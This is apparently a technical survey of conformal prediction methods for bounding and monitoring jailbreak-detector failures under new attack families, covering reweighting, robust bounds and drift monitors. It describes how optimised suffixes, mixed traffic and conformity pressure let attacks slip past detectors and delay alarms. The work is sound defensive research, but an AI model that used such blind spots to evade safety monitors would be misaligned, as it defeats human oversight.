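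In a control experiment, Leong randomly split prompts from a single source into groups labeled "old" and "new". Using Text-Moderation's embeddings, logistic regression told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on the prompts it was trained on, but did little better than chance on others. It had overfit to chance differences between the groups, and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum. DeBERTa's embeddings did not have this problem. Leong could not run the control on the two large classifiers.

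The optimised suffixes are the closest of the three collections to a deliberate attack on the detector, because an attacker's program optimised them against DeBERTa itself. On these prompts, reweighting raised DeBERTa's coverage by only two points. Almost 93% of the calibration weights were at the minimum, because the suffixes had moved DeBERTa's embeddings into a region with hardly any calibration prompts.

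Even the successful results are not a clean test of weighted conformal prediction, because the labels changed along with the inputs. All the calibration prompts were harmless, and all the test prompts counted as harmful. A classifier that called every prompt harmless would make no errors on the calibration set and then fail on every test prompt, and reweighting the harmless prompts could not reveal this. In addition, 14% to 20% of the paraphrases that Leong checked were refusals by the model asked to write them.

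Leong also did not measure how often the sets contained both labels. A set with both labels always includes the right answer, but Leong's system abstains when it produces one. DeBERTa's 98.5% coverage on the public jailbreaks is well above the 90% target, and some of it may have come from abstaining more often. Leong acknowledges these limits and describes the reweighting as a heuristic without a guarantee.

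### Weights chosen in advance

A developer can avoid estimating density ratios by choosing the weights before seeing the data, for example by giving recent attacks more weight than old ones. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* proves a bound for this approach that makes no assumption about how the data changed. With fixed weights w₁ to wₙ between 0 and 1, and a weight of 1 for the new example,

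loss of coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the sequence of examples and the same sequence with the new example and example i swapped. When the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the distance between the two examples' distributions.

Suppose a developer has 200 independent calibration attacks. Half are old, with a distance t of 0.9 from the new attacks, and half are recent, with a distance of 0.02. By the formula, dᵢ is at most 0.99 for the old attacks and about 0.04 for the recent ones. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 51 percentage points. If the developer gives the old attacks no weight, coverage could fall by up to about 4 points.

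Fixed weights, unlike density-ratio weights, keep the full guarantee if the data are exchangeable. They also allow for a small change in how often the same input leads to failure. But, as with equal weights, the bound offers no useful protection when every calibration attack is completely unlike the new attack family.

A stronger version of the bound compares the detector's scores for the old and new attacks instead of the attacks themselves. A new family written in unfamiliar language may cause little loss if the detector gives it similar scores to the old attacks. However, the developer can't check this without scoring confirmed attacks from the new family.

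*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* suggests giving older data steadily less weight when data drift gradually, and tests its approach on Australian electricity data. Coverage from ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while coverage from the weighted version stayed close to 90%. An attack family that appears suddenly is a harder case, because on its first day even the most recent calibration attacks predate it.

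### Capping the weights or resampling the data

Lin and colleagues turn each prompt into an embedding and train a classifier to estimate density ratios. They limit the new prompt's weight by replacing it with the largest weight in the calibration set, which gives one threshold for the whole batch of new prompts.

In the example with 200 attacks, this would lower the new prompt's weight from 5 to 2 and its share of the total from 11% to 4.9%. The detector could then use the highest calibration score as its threshold instead of blocking everything. In general, if the effective sample size is m, the share at infinity lies between 1/(m + 1) and 1/(√m + 1). The threshold therefore tends to be stricter when few old prompts resemble the new ones.

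The cap weakens the guarantee because coverage can now fall below the target by a weighted average of distances between score distributions, much as it can with fixed weights. Lin and colleagues show that this shortfall is small if prompts with similar embeddings get similar scores. They acknowledge that when scores change sharply between the old and new prompts, the calibration data provide little information about the new ones.

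They tested the method on multiple-choice exam questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. The target was 90% coverage, and for several of the 16 models, ordinary conformal prediction fell below it on more than half the pairs. The new method raised median coverage for every model and helped most where the ordinary method had done worst, though it made the sets of possible answers modestly larger. But the exam questions weren't written to exploit the models' weaknesses, as an attacker's prompts would be, so the experiment resembles a change of topic more than a new jailbreak method.

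Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, use the density ratio to select data instead of weighting it. They mainly aim to help developers choose a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives) by putting an upper bound on a risk such as the toxicity of its answers. To handle covariate shift, they keep each scored old example with a probability proportional to its estimated ratio, so the remaining examples resemble a sample from the new distribution. They then calculate the bound as usual and widen it to allow for errors in the ratios.

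Resampling also has the overlap problem. With a maximum ratio of 5, each of the 10 heavier attacks in the earlier example would have a 40% chance of staying in the sample, and each of the 190 lighter ones a 2% chance. On average, fewer than eight of the 200 would remain, which is too few for a 95% conformal threshold.

Zollo and colleagues tested their method on a shift from ordinary chat to prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They had toxicity scores for answers to 40,000 ordinary prompts, along with 38,961 adversarial prompts without scores. They bounded the median toxicity of a chatbot's answers to the adversarial prompts:

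| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound from ordinary prompts | 0.00078 |
| Bound after correcting for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Measured on adversarial prompts | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound was slightly too low. The corrected bound was valid, but it was almost 19 times the measured value. The median is also a poor measure of jailbreak risk, since it would stay low even if 40% of the adversarial prompts produced extremely toxic answers.

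The two methods handle extreme weights differently. Lin and colleagues cap them to keep the threshold usable, which weakens the guarantee. Zollo and colleagues keep a formal guarantee under covariate shift, but their bound is loose. Both methods need unscored prompts from the new distribution. Zollo and colleagues see no clear way to give a useful bound when the new distribution could be anything and no data from it are available.

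### A shift that leaves the inputs unchanged

Some attacks can break a conformal guarantee without changing the inputs that the weights depend on. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) study language models that see other models' answers before giving their own. They calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. Then they gave the models the same kinds of question but added an invented conversation in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer.

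Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. It rose to about 94% when the other participants disagreed or all gave the right answer, so the drop came from their agreement on a wrong answer, not from the conversation itself.

Reweighting the questions can't fix this. The questions came from the same distribution in calibration and testing, so every density ratio was 1 and the weighted threshold was the same as the ordinary one. Knowing in advance which questions the attacker would target wouldn't help either, because a question gets the same weight with or without the misleading conversation.

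Jailbreaks can cause the same problem if a developer bases the weights on what the attacker requests. Tehabsim and colleagues tested SAA suffixes that hid harmful requests from MTK on Llama-3. The suffixes didn't change the requests, so weights based on the requests would all have been 1.

The developer could instead treat the whole context, including the other participants' answers, as the input. The change would then count as covariate shift, but the old and new inputs would not overlap because the calibration data contained no such conversations. Hu and Su add that the attacker can rewrite the conversation after seeing any estimate the developer makes, so there is no fixed distribution to calculate a ratio for.

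An attacker can also greatly reduce coverage on some questions while changing the average only a little. When Hu and Su attacked only the 10% of questions on which the models were least confident, coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. Overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

Calibrating on answers that the models gave under this pressure restored 90% coverage, but it requires the developer to anticipate the attack. It also made the system much less useful. The average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four possible answers. The system was meant to act without a person's approval only when a set contained a single answer, which was the case for 3.6% of the questions, compared with 44.6% under the original calibration without an attack.

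## Bounds that allow for attack families not yet seen

Reweighting requires examples of the new attacks, and calibrating under attack requires the developer to guess what they will look like. A developer can still state a guarantee about attacks no one has seen by assuming limits on what they could be. The developer might assume that future attacks are a mixture of known families, that they lie within some distance of known attacks, or that new families come from the same process as the old ones. Guarantees based on these assumptions usually require blocking more harmless prompts or collecting more calibration data.

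### Every mixture of known families

*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) gives a rule that works for several data sources at once and for any mixture of them. To apply it to jailbreaks, a developer treats each attack family as a source and compares every new prompt with the calibration attacks from each family. Each comparison produces a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of that family's calibration attacks that look at least as harmless as the new prompt. The detector lets a prompt through only if all of its p-values are below α, where α is again the miss rate the developer will accept.

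The detector then catches an attack from any known family with probability at least 1 − α, as in split conformal prediction with that family alone. The detection rate for a mixture of these families is a weighted average of their individual rates, so it is also at least 1 − α. The developer doesn't need to know the mixture or which family a prompt came from.

If one detector scores every prompt, this rule amounts to using the strictest family's threshold. This can add few false alarms. On Llama-2, for example, MTK caught every SAA prompt with only a small rise in false alarms. But if each family has its own detector, the false alarms can add up. Twelve detectors that each flag 2% of harmless prompts could together flag as many as 24%.

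Yang and Jin make the prediction sets smaller by training a single score for all the sources. In a simulation with three sources, their sets were 34% smaller on average than those from combining the sources' separate sets, and still met the 90% coverage target. But Yang and Jin also prove that the smallest possible sets cover at least one source at exactly the target rate. A detector tuned this closely has no margin for a new attack family that is slightly harder to catch than the hardest known one.

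Another way to reduce false alarms is to estimate the mixture of attack families. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to estimate how likely an input is to have come from each known source, then weight the calibration data accordingly. Suppose a threshold of 44 catches 99% of role-play attacks and 90% of translated ones, and catching 95% of translated attacks takes a threshold of 61. A developer who wants to catch at least 95% of each family must use 61. If four-fifths of the attacks are role-play and the rest are translated, a threshold of 44 already catches 97.2% overall.

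This guarantee depends on the classifier. One version of the method averages the classifier's estimates over a batch of new inputs and requires those averages to be right for every mixture that might occur. A new family makes that impossible, because the classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 over the known families. If the classifier assigns the new attacks to role-play, the threshold stays at 44 no matter how poorly it works on those attacks.

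A new attack family can be far outside the known mixtures. In Wang, Ji and colleagues' guardrail comparison, WildGuard would miss at most 6% of any mixture of the first five attacks, but it missed 98% of X-Teaming attacks. Qian and colleagues note that the multi-distribution method doesn't test whether prompts come from outside the known sources, so the developer would get no warning.

### A limit on how far the attacks can move

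A developer can allow for any distribution of attacks within a stated distance of the calibration data, without listing the possible families. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measures this distance with f-divergences, which depend on how far the ratio of the two distributions' densities departs from 1. It shows that protecting against every distribution within a distance ρ requires only an ordinary threshold with a higher target.

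For one common choice, the chi-squared divergence, a threshold that catches a share β of the old attacks catches at least

β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

of the new ones. To guarantee 95% with ρ = 0.01, the developer needs a threshold that catches about 97.3% of old attacks. With ρ = 0.1, it must catch about 99.1%. Underestimating the distance weakens the guarantee gradually. If the developer plans for 0.01 and the true distance is 0.1, the detector still catches at least 90%. (These figures leave out a small correction for the size of the calibration set.)

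Choosing ρ is the hard part. Some shift is likely even without an attacker. Cauchois and colleagues cite two standard image-recognition tests that other researchers rebuilt by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one new version and by more than 11% on the other.

They suggest choosing ρ by finding groups of similar calibration examples on which the model does badly, then making ρ large enough to restore coverage for most of those groups. They reason that future data could differ from today's average as much as parts of today's data already do, and they call the method heuristic. For jailbreaks, it would protect against a shift towards the hardest known attacks, but it may not protect against a new family, which can be harder than any of them.

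The choice of divergence also excludes some new attack families. Cauchois and colleagues use only divergences that become infinite when the new attacks can have scores that the old ones never had, so no finite ρ includes a family that produces such scores.

### When a share of attacks could be anything

Total variation distance has no such restriction. If the new distribution is within a distance ε of the old one, up to a share ε of the attacks can be replaced by anything at all. In the worst case, the detector misses all the replacements, and they take the place of attacks it would have caught. So if it misses a share α of the old attacks,

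worst-case miss rate = α + ε

A developer who wants to miss at most 5% of all attacks must therefore reserve part of that 5% for attacks from unseen families, which could take any form. The rest is the miss rate allowed on known attacks, and a lower rate requires more calibration attacks before any finite threshold can guarantee it.

| Share that could be anything (ε) | Miss rate allowed on known attacks | Minimum calibration attacks |
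|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 4% | 24 |
| 3% | 2% | 49 |
| 4% | 1% | 99 |
| 4.9% | 0.1% | 999 |
| 5% | 0% | No number is enough |

Once ε reaches 5%, the developer can meet the limit only by blocking everything, because the new attacks could use any kind of prompt that the detector lets through. More calibration data cannot change this. If the new attacks replace caught and missed attacks in proportion, the worst case is slightly better, at (1 − ε)α + ε, but it still allows no misses once ε reaches 5%.

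*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) also allows for small changes. In its model, every attack can change a little, and a share ε of them can change without limit. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes the resulting adjustment, which raises the target from 1 − α to 1 − α + ε and then adds the largest score change that a small alteration can cause.

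In the earlier example with nine calibration attacks, a target of 80% gave a threshold of 44. Suppose small alterations can raise a score by up to 5 points and 10% of attacks could be anything. The target becomes 90%, which raises the threshold to 61, the highest calibration score, and adding the 5 points raises it to 66. If 20% of attacks could be anything, the target becomes 100% and the detector must flag every prompt.

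To use these bounds, the developer has to justify a value of ε. Records of past attacks could show how quickly earlier families spread, but Kaur knows of no large public corpus of real attacks. The share also changes over time. A new method might account for 1% of attacks in its first week and half of them a month later, so a developer who expects to notice it quickly could justify a small ε only for that first week. For an attacker who uses only the new method, ε is 100% from the first attempt, so a small average ε offers little reassurance when a single success could do great harm.

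The bound may be too pessimistic if the limit applies to harmful outputs, since the model refuses some attacks that the detector misses. If no new family could succeed more than 20% of the time, ε could reach 25% before it used up the 5% limit. But X-Teaming succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail, so a developer would need strong evidence for a cap as low as 20%.

### Small changes to known attacks

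Adversarially robust conformal prediction assumes a limit on how much an attacker can change each input. Gendler and colleagues proposed a method for images in 2021, and *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) explains and corrects it.

The method adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their scores, which keeps the score from changing sharply when the input changes slightly. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker can move the input by a distance of at most r, the score (after rescaling) can rise by at most r/σ. The developer adds r/σ to the threshold, so the detector catches the altered input whenever it would have caught the original at the old threshold.

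Yan and colleagues found a gap in this guarantee. A computer can average only a limited number of noisy copies, and the original method did not account for the resulting error. When they corrected for it, the prediction sets on three standard image collections included every possible label, which made the method useless. An equally cautious jailbreak filter would flag every prompt. Yan and colleagues then made the prediction sets several times smaller by changing how the model calculates and learns its scores.

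For images, r is the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that earlier methods based on this kind of averaging work only for that distance. Text has no obvious equivalent. The closest is in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), which describes noise that randomly flips bits in binary data. A developer might adapt this to limit how many characters or words an attacker can change.

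Such a limit would work for an attack that alters a few letters of a known prompt, but not for a Bengali translation, which changes every character, or a persuasive rewrite, which can change every word. A limit loose enough to include those would also include a huge number of unrelated harmless texts. The number of changes is also a poor measure of danger, since replacing one word can make a harmless request harmful.

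Distances between embeddings follow meaning more closely, but attackers don't have to keep them small, as the optimised suffixes in Leong's experiment showed.

### Families as the sample

The remaining approach treats each attack family as one draw from a population of families. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) developed it for grouped data, such as repeated measurements on each of several patients. The paper's simplest method picks one observation at random from each group.

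A developer with K known families would pick one attack from each. If the new family is exchangeable with the known ones, an attack from it is exchangeable with the K selected attacks, and split conformal prediction applies as usual. The sample size is the number of families, so a 95% coverage target requires at least 19 families.

Picking one attack per family discards most of the data. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) instead uses every attack, giving each of the K calibration families a weight of 1/(K + 1) and dividing it equally among the family's attacks. The remaining 1/(K + 1) is placed at infinity to represent the new family. The running total of the weights then determines the threshold, as in weighted conformal prediction.

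A 95% bound still requires at least 19 families. With twelve families, the weight at infinity is 1/13, or 7.7%, so the running total cannot reach 95% at any finite score, even with a million attacks per family. The developer could leave out the weight at infinity, but Lee and colleagues show that this gives a weaker guarantee. With twelve families, the guarantee falls from 95% to 12/13 of 95%, or 87.7%.

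Their simulations show the same trade-off. With a coverage target of 80% and 10 calibration groups, the full method covered 85.5% of new observations and the version without the weight at infinity covered 76.6%. With 50 groups, the figures were 81.3% and 79.5%.

Like the earlier conformal guarantees, this one is an average, so a detector could meet a 95% target and still miss every attack from one family in 20. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, offer a guarantee about a whole new group instead. For jailbreaks, it would say that the detector catches at least a share 1 − α of a new family's attacks, with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer takes three steps:

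1. For each of K families that played no part in training the detector, find the threshold that catches a share 1 − α of its attacks, with the usual conformal correction.
2. Sort these K thresholds from lowest to highest.
3. Use the one in position ⌈(1 − δ)(K + 1)⌉.

With 19 families and δ = 5%, this threshold is the strictest of the 19. With 39 families it is the second strictest, so one unusually difficult family no longer determines the false-positive rate.

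The same ranking argument applies directly to failure rates. Suppose a developer has measured failure rates for K families, using the same number of attacks for each, and a new family's measured rate is exchangeable with them. Each of the K + 1 rates is equally likely to be the highest if there are no ties, so

chance that the new family is worse than all K known ones ≤ 1/(K + 1)

With twelve families, the chance is at most 7.7%. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 families, and reducing it to 1% takes 99.

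This bound is simple, but it can be very loose. A developer could use Tehabsim and colleagues' tests on Llama-3 to state with 92.3% confidence that MTK would do no worse on a new family than on the worst of the twelve. But MTK missed almost all attacks from the worst family, SAA, so the bound would allow it to miss almost all attacks from a new family too.

The bound also doesn't limit how much worse the new family could be. Wang, Ji and colleagues ran nine attacks without a guardrail, and one of them, X-Teaming, succeeded almost twice as often as any of the others. A developer who had tested a random eight of the nine would have had a one-in-nine chance of leaving out X-Teaming.

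A few examples from the new family may not help. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) combines examples from a new group with data from known groups. It uses some of the new examples to adjust the scores and the rest to help set the threshold. The method assumes that the new group will eventually be as large as a randomly chosen known one, and it places weight at infinity for the examples still to come. With twelve known families of 100 attacks each and ten attacks from the new family, that weight is 7.9%, so a 95% threshold is still infinite. Ordinary split conformal prediction would give a finite 95% threshold with nineteen attacks from the new family and none of the old data.

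### Are new families drawn like the old ones?

The statistical papers use examples such as patients, classrooms and electrodes, which nobody chooses in order to make a prediction fail. Attack families are different because their inventors copy from each other and attackers keep the methods that work.

Attack families can copy from one another and still be exchangeable, as long as new families copy as much as old ones did. But the bound can be too low if a developer counts close variants as separate families and then applies it to a more original one. Six of the nine attack types in Obidov and colleagues' test search for a string of tokens to add to the request. If those six behave alike, the test contains four kinds of attack, and the chance that a fifth kind is worse than all of them could be as high as 20%. Counting all nine separately would lower that limit to 10%. A developer could reach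 the minimum of 19 families by splitting ten into two versions each, without learning anything about new families.

Selection is a more serious problem. If an attacker tries five new methods and uses only the best, the chance that it beats all twelve known families is 5/17, or about 29%, even if all five are exchangeable with the known families. The known families were also selected, since they became known because they worked. But they worked against earlier systems, and developers have since trained models and detectors to stop them but have not yet done this for new methods.

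A developer could look for this effect by running published attacks against one current system in order of publication. If publication order has no bearing on success, the second attack has a one-in-two chance of setting a new record for success, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. Twelve attacks would then set about three records on average, counting the first. The number varies by chance, so four or five records would be weak evidence, but eight or nine would be strong evidence that newer attacks are not exchangeable with older ones.

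## Detecting a new attack family in incoming prompts

If new attack families are harder to stop than known ones, a bound computed before release can become wrong without anyone noticing. A developer can look for signs of this by running a monitor, a program that raises an alarm when incoming prompts no longer resemble the calibration data. A monitor can shorten the time the developer relies on an outdated estimate, but it can't prevent the first successes of a new attack.

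### Inputs, scores and failures

Some monitors track the prompts themselves, usually through embeddings or the protected model's internal representations, while others track the scores that a detector gives the prompts. Both kinds can run on every prompt without anyone checking the outcome. Tracking the failure rate takes more work because people or a judge model have to decide which prompts were attacks and which of those attacks produced harmful output. Statisticians call these decisions outcome labels.

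A monitor needs outcome labels to measure risk, because the inputs, the scores and the failure rate can change independently. For example, a new school year can bring thousands of requests for help with essays, which changes the inputs but not how often attacks succeed. If attackers find a suffix that makes harmful requests score like harmless ones, failures can multiply while the scores hardly change.

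Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises the failure rate by more than a chosen tolerance, and benign otherwise. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, then tested it on digits they had blurred, moved to one side or overlaid with a zigzag. Moving a digit is arguably the mildest of these changes to a human reader, but it was the only one that consistently raised the error rate by more than their tolerance of ten percentage points. An input monitor could have raised an alarm for all three.

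### Tracking the failure rate

The method that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose has three steps:

1. Before release, measure the failure rate on labelled examples and compute an upper bound on the true rate.
2. After release, compute a lower bound on the average failure rate so far, and update it whenever new labels arrive.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

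A developer with an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate and a tolerance of four percentage points would get an alarm once the evidence showed that the rate after release had averaged more than 5%.

Ordinary statistical tests don't work here because the developer checks the result repeatedly. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, run on fresh data every day, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰). Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. If the average failure rate never exceeds the tolerated level, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most 5%, or whatever level the developer chose. This anytime guarantee holds however long the monitor runs and however often the developer looks, even if labels arrive late, and it makes no assumption about how the attacks change. It limits only false alarms,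 not how long the monitor takes to detect a real problem.

Because the method tracks the average since release, a long period with few successful attacks can delay the alarm. Suppose 1% of the first 10,000 attacks succeed, and then a new family with a 20% success rate replaces all the others. The overall average passes 5% only after about 2,670 more attacks, about 530 of them successful. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a separate test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This reacts to recent data but weakens the guarantee. The developer can then ensure only a minimum average time until a false alarm, and can no longer limit the chance of ever having one.

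The delay also depends on how much the new attacks raise the failure rate. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay varies inversely with the increase in risk. A family that raises the failure rate only slightly can go unnoticed for a long time.

With jailbreaks, the main obstacle is getting the labels. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and a fifth of attacks succeed, reviewers who sample answers at random will find, on average, one harmful answer in 5,000. They could save time by reading only the prompts a detector flagged, but they would never count the attacks it missed.

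*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many automatic labels, such as a judge model's, with a few human ones. Suppose a judge marks 12% of 10,000 recent answers as harmful. People then check 200 other recent answers and find 8% harmful, where the judge had marked 11%. The judge overcounted by three percentage points on the checked answers, so subtracting three points from 12% gives a corrected estimate of 9%. The method's guarantee on false alarms holds however inaccurate the judge is, because people check new examples in every round. Methods that use no human labels need assumptions about the model's accuracy that Zhang, Cai and colleagues describe as difficult to validate.

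Fresh labels matter for new attack families because judges make more mistakes on some families than on others. But if the new family accounts for 5% of the answers, a sample of 200 answers will contain only about ten from that family.

### Betting that the prompts have changed

A developer doesn't need outcome labels to test whether incoming prompts are exchangeable with the calibration set. A conformal test martingale does this with imaginary bets. Each new prompt gets a conformal p-value, which here is roughly the share of earlier prompts that look at least as unusual. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and no betting strategy makes money on average. Once unusual prompts start to arrive, small p-values become common, and betting on them makes money.

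In one version, the bettor starts with 1 unit and multiplies it after each prompt by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is a number between −1 and 1 that the bettor chooses before seeing p. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. A result called Ville's inequality says that if the prompts are exchangeable, the chance that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false.

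If every new prompt had a p-value of 0.1, the wealth would pass 100 after 14 prompts. The test is much slower when the new attacks are mixed with ordinary traffic. If only 5% of prompts were attacks with a p-value of 0.1 and the others were unchanged, the wealth would take about 2,000 prompts to reach 100 even with the best fixed bet, and about 100 of those prompts would be attacks.

An alarm from this test means that the data have changed, but the change may be harmless. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated slow changes, the martingale behaved much the same whether or not the change reduced accuracy. They also note that if later prompts join the comparison set, new data can become the "new normal" and the wealth can start to fall again. A test that begins after the change may never detect it, because all of its data look alike.

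*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to reduce unnecessary alarms. It runs two martingales, one that uses only the inputs and one that also uses labels to measure the model's errors. When the first detects a change, WATCH switches to weighted conformal prediction. If reweighting accounts for the change, the second martingale stays low and raises no alarm.

When the second martingale raises an alarm, the first helps identify the cause. If both have detected a change, the inputs have probably moved too far from the calibration data for reweighting to work, as would often happen with an unfamiliar jailbreak method. If only the second has, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

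In a test on medical spending data, an ordinary martingale raised an alarm during a shift that did not reduce coverage, while WATCH did not. Prinster and colleagues also compared WATCH with a version of the risk tracking proposed by Podkopaev and Ramdas, limiting each method's probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. On three datasets where the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for risk tracking.

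The difference was much smaller when both methods controlled only the average time to a false alarm, which Prinster and colleagues set at 20,000 observations. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 observations to raise an alarm, and risk tracking took 111, 154 and 193. Much of the advantage therefore depended on the stricter guarantee. Risk tracking also raises an alarm only when there is evidence that failures have increased, while a martingale responds to any change in the pattern of errors.

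None of these datasets contained jailbreaks, and WATCH would be harder to use on jailbreak prompts. Its second martingale needs labels, and its density ratios are hard to estimate from prompt embeddings, as Leong's collapsed weights showed. The false-alarm guarantee also requires that new data not depend on the order in which earlier data arrived, a condition Prinster and colleagues added in a correction to their paper. An attacker who keeps revising the latest prompt would violate this condition, so false alarms could exceed the limit even if the attack method was old.

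### Comparing recent attacks with each known family

Qian and colleagues designed their alarm for unseen families, Persist-3, to test whether any known family can explain the recent attacks. The monitor uses the protected model's internal representation of each prompt, so it can run before the model answers and needs no outcome labels. It works in four steps:

1. Measure how far the prompt's representation lies from the centre of each known family, allowing for how spread out that family is. Convert each distance into a conformal p-value, which is low if the prompt lies unusually far out.
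2. Take −ln p as the evidence against each family, and average it over the last ten prompts.
3. Find the family with the lowest average. This is the known family that best explains the ten prompts.
4. Raise an alarm if even this lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

When the prompts come from a known family, the average evidence against that family is about 1. The threshold in the main experiment was 2.556, so the p-values for each known family have to average below about 8% (as a geometric mean) before the method detects a new family. Qian and colleagues chose the threshold using only known families.

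The tests of Persist-3 covered eleven attack methods, four models and two sets of harmful requests. Each of 330 configurations left one attack family out of the calibration data. Persist-3 then ran on streams of 1,000 attack prompts, with the first 500 from a known family and the last 500 from the one left out. It detected 45.8% of the unseen families, with a 95% interval from 33.5% to 62.7%. It raised no false alarms in 1,835 streams from a single known family, and it raised alarms in only 0.6% of streams that switched between two known families.

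A detector called SR-DKW did better, detecting 64.8% of the unseen families, again with no false alarms in the 1,835 streams. It also uses a p-value for each family, but it adds up evidence over the whole stream. When Qian and colleagues limited its memory to ten prompts, it detected 37.7%, so much of its success came from accumulating weak evidence.

That long memory can also let false evidence accumulate. In a follow-up experiment with fixed thresholds, the share of single-family streams with a false alarm rose from 0% at 40 prompts to 14.8% at 1,000 for SR-DKW, and from 0.05% to 1% for Persist-3. Neither detector guarantees a limit on false alarms that holds for streams of any length, so a developer would have to calibrate it on streams as long as those it will monitor.

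### Which new families are easy to detect

Persist-3's detection rate for an unseen family depended almost entirely on how far that family was from the nearest known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven attack methods. Qian and colleagues measure this distance as a margin, the amount by which the average evidence against the closest known family exceeds the threshold. Being far from the other families doesn't help if the new prompts fit one known family well enough.

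They also prove how many recent prompts are enough to detect a family with a given margin Δ:

W ≥ b² / (2Δ²) × ln(LK/η)

Here W is the number of prompts in the average, K is the number of known families, L is the number of consecutive crossings needed for an alarm, and η is the acceptable chance of a miss once the recent prompts all come from the new family. The most evidence one prompt can provide is b = ln(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration prompts per family.

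Suppose a developer has ten known families with 100 calibration prompts each, requires three crossings and accepts a 5% chance of a miss. Then b is ln 101, or about 4.62, and ln(3 × 10/0.05) is about 6.40. For a margin of 1, the formula gives 4.62²/2 × 6.40, or about 68 prompts. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts to about 270.

The formula is a worst-case bound, so a shorter window may be enough in practice. But it gives no 5% guarantee for the ten-prompt window that Persist-3 uses. With a threshold of 2.556, the largest possible margin in this example is about 2.06, and even that margin requires about 16 prompts for the guarantee.

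The margin can't be known before the new family appears, and it can be negative. Qian and colleagues prove that if a new family produces the same pattern of p-values as a known one, no detector that relies on those p-values can tell them apart, however long it runs. The new family could still succeed more often than the known one, for example because of a difference that the distance measure doesn't capture.

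### Attack streams in real traffic

The streams in these experiments contained only attacks, and each segment came from a single family. In real traffic, attacks would first have to be separated from other prompts, as reweighting also requires. If the existing detector did this, the attacks it missed would never reach the monitor.

Attacks from different families would also arrive mixed together. Suppose each prompt from a new family is as unusual as we can measure with 100 calibration prompts, giving evidence of 4.6, and the other prompts fit one known family and give about 1 each. The average over the last ten prompts passes 2.556 only if about half of them come from the new family. When Qian and colleagues alternated between unseen and known attacks every 12 prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm during 45% of the unseen segments. When they alternated every three prompts, it did so during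 8%, although 61% of the streams still produced an alarm at some point.

Mixing known families causes the opposite problem, false alarms, because Persist-3 requires one family to explain all ten recent prompts. It raised false alarms in 61% of streams that switched between known families every five prompts. A threshold that works for every mixture of known families would still be valid in these streams, so Qian and colleagues say that an alarm doesn't show that coverage has been lost.

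An alarm can still be useful if it leads to closer checks. Qian and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2 and assumed that, after an alarm, reviewers would stop every later attack in the stream. The detector MTK alone blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%, and adding SR-DKW raised it to 49.7%. With Persist-3, reviewers had to examine 100 additional prompts to stop about seven more successful attacks. All of those prompts were attacks, so the replay does not show how many harmless prompts reviewers would have to read.

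### Watching a detector's scores

A detector's scores are the signal that takes the least extra work to monitor, since the detector already produces them. Leong used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic to compare the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample of scores from harmless prompts. For any score, one can calculate the share of recent prompts that scored below it and the share of reference prompts that did. The KS statistic is the largest difference between these two shares across all scores.

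The main experiment had 800 cases, combining four safety classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection, such as public jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests. In 86.8% of cases, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With the shorter window, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 shifted streams, so the other 13.2% of cases failed because of false alarms rather than missed shifts.

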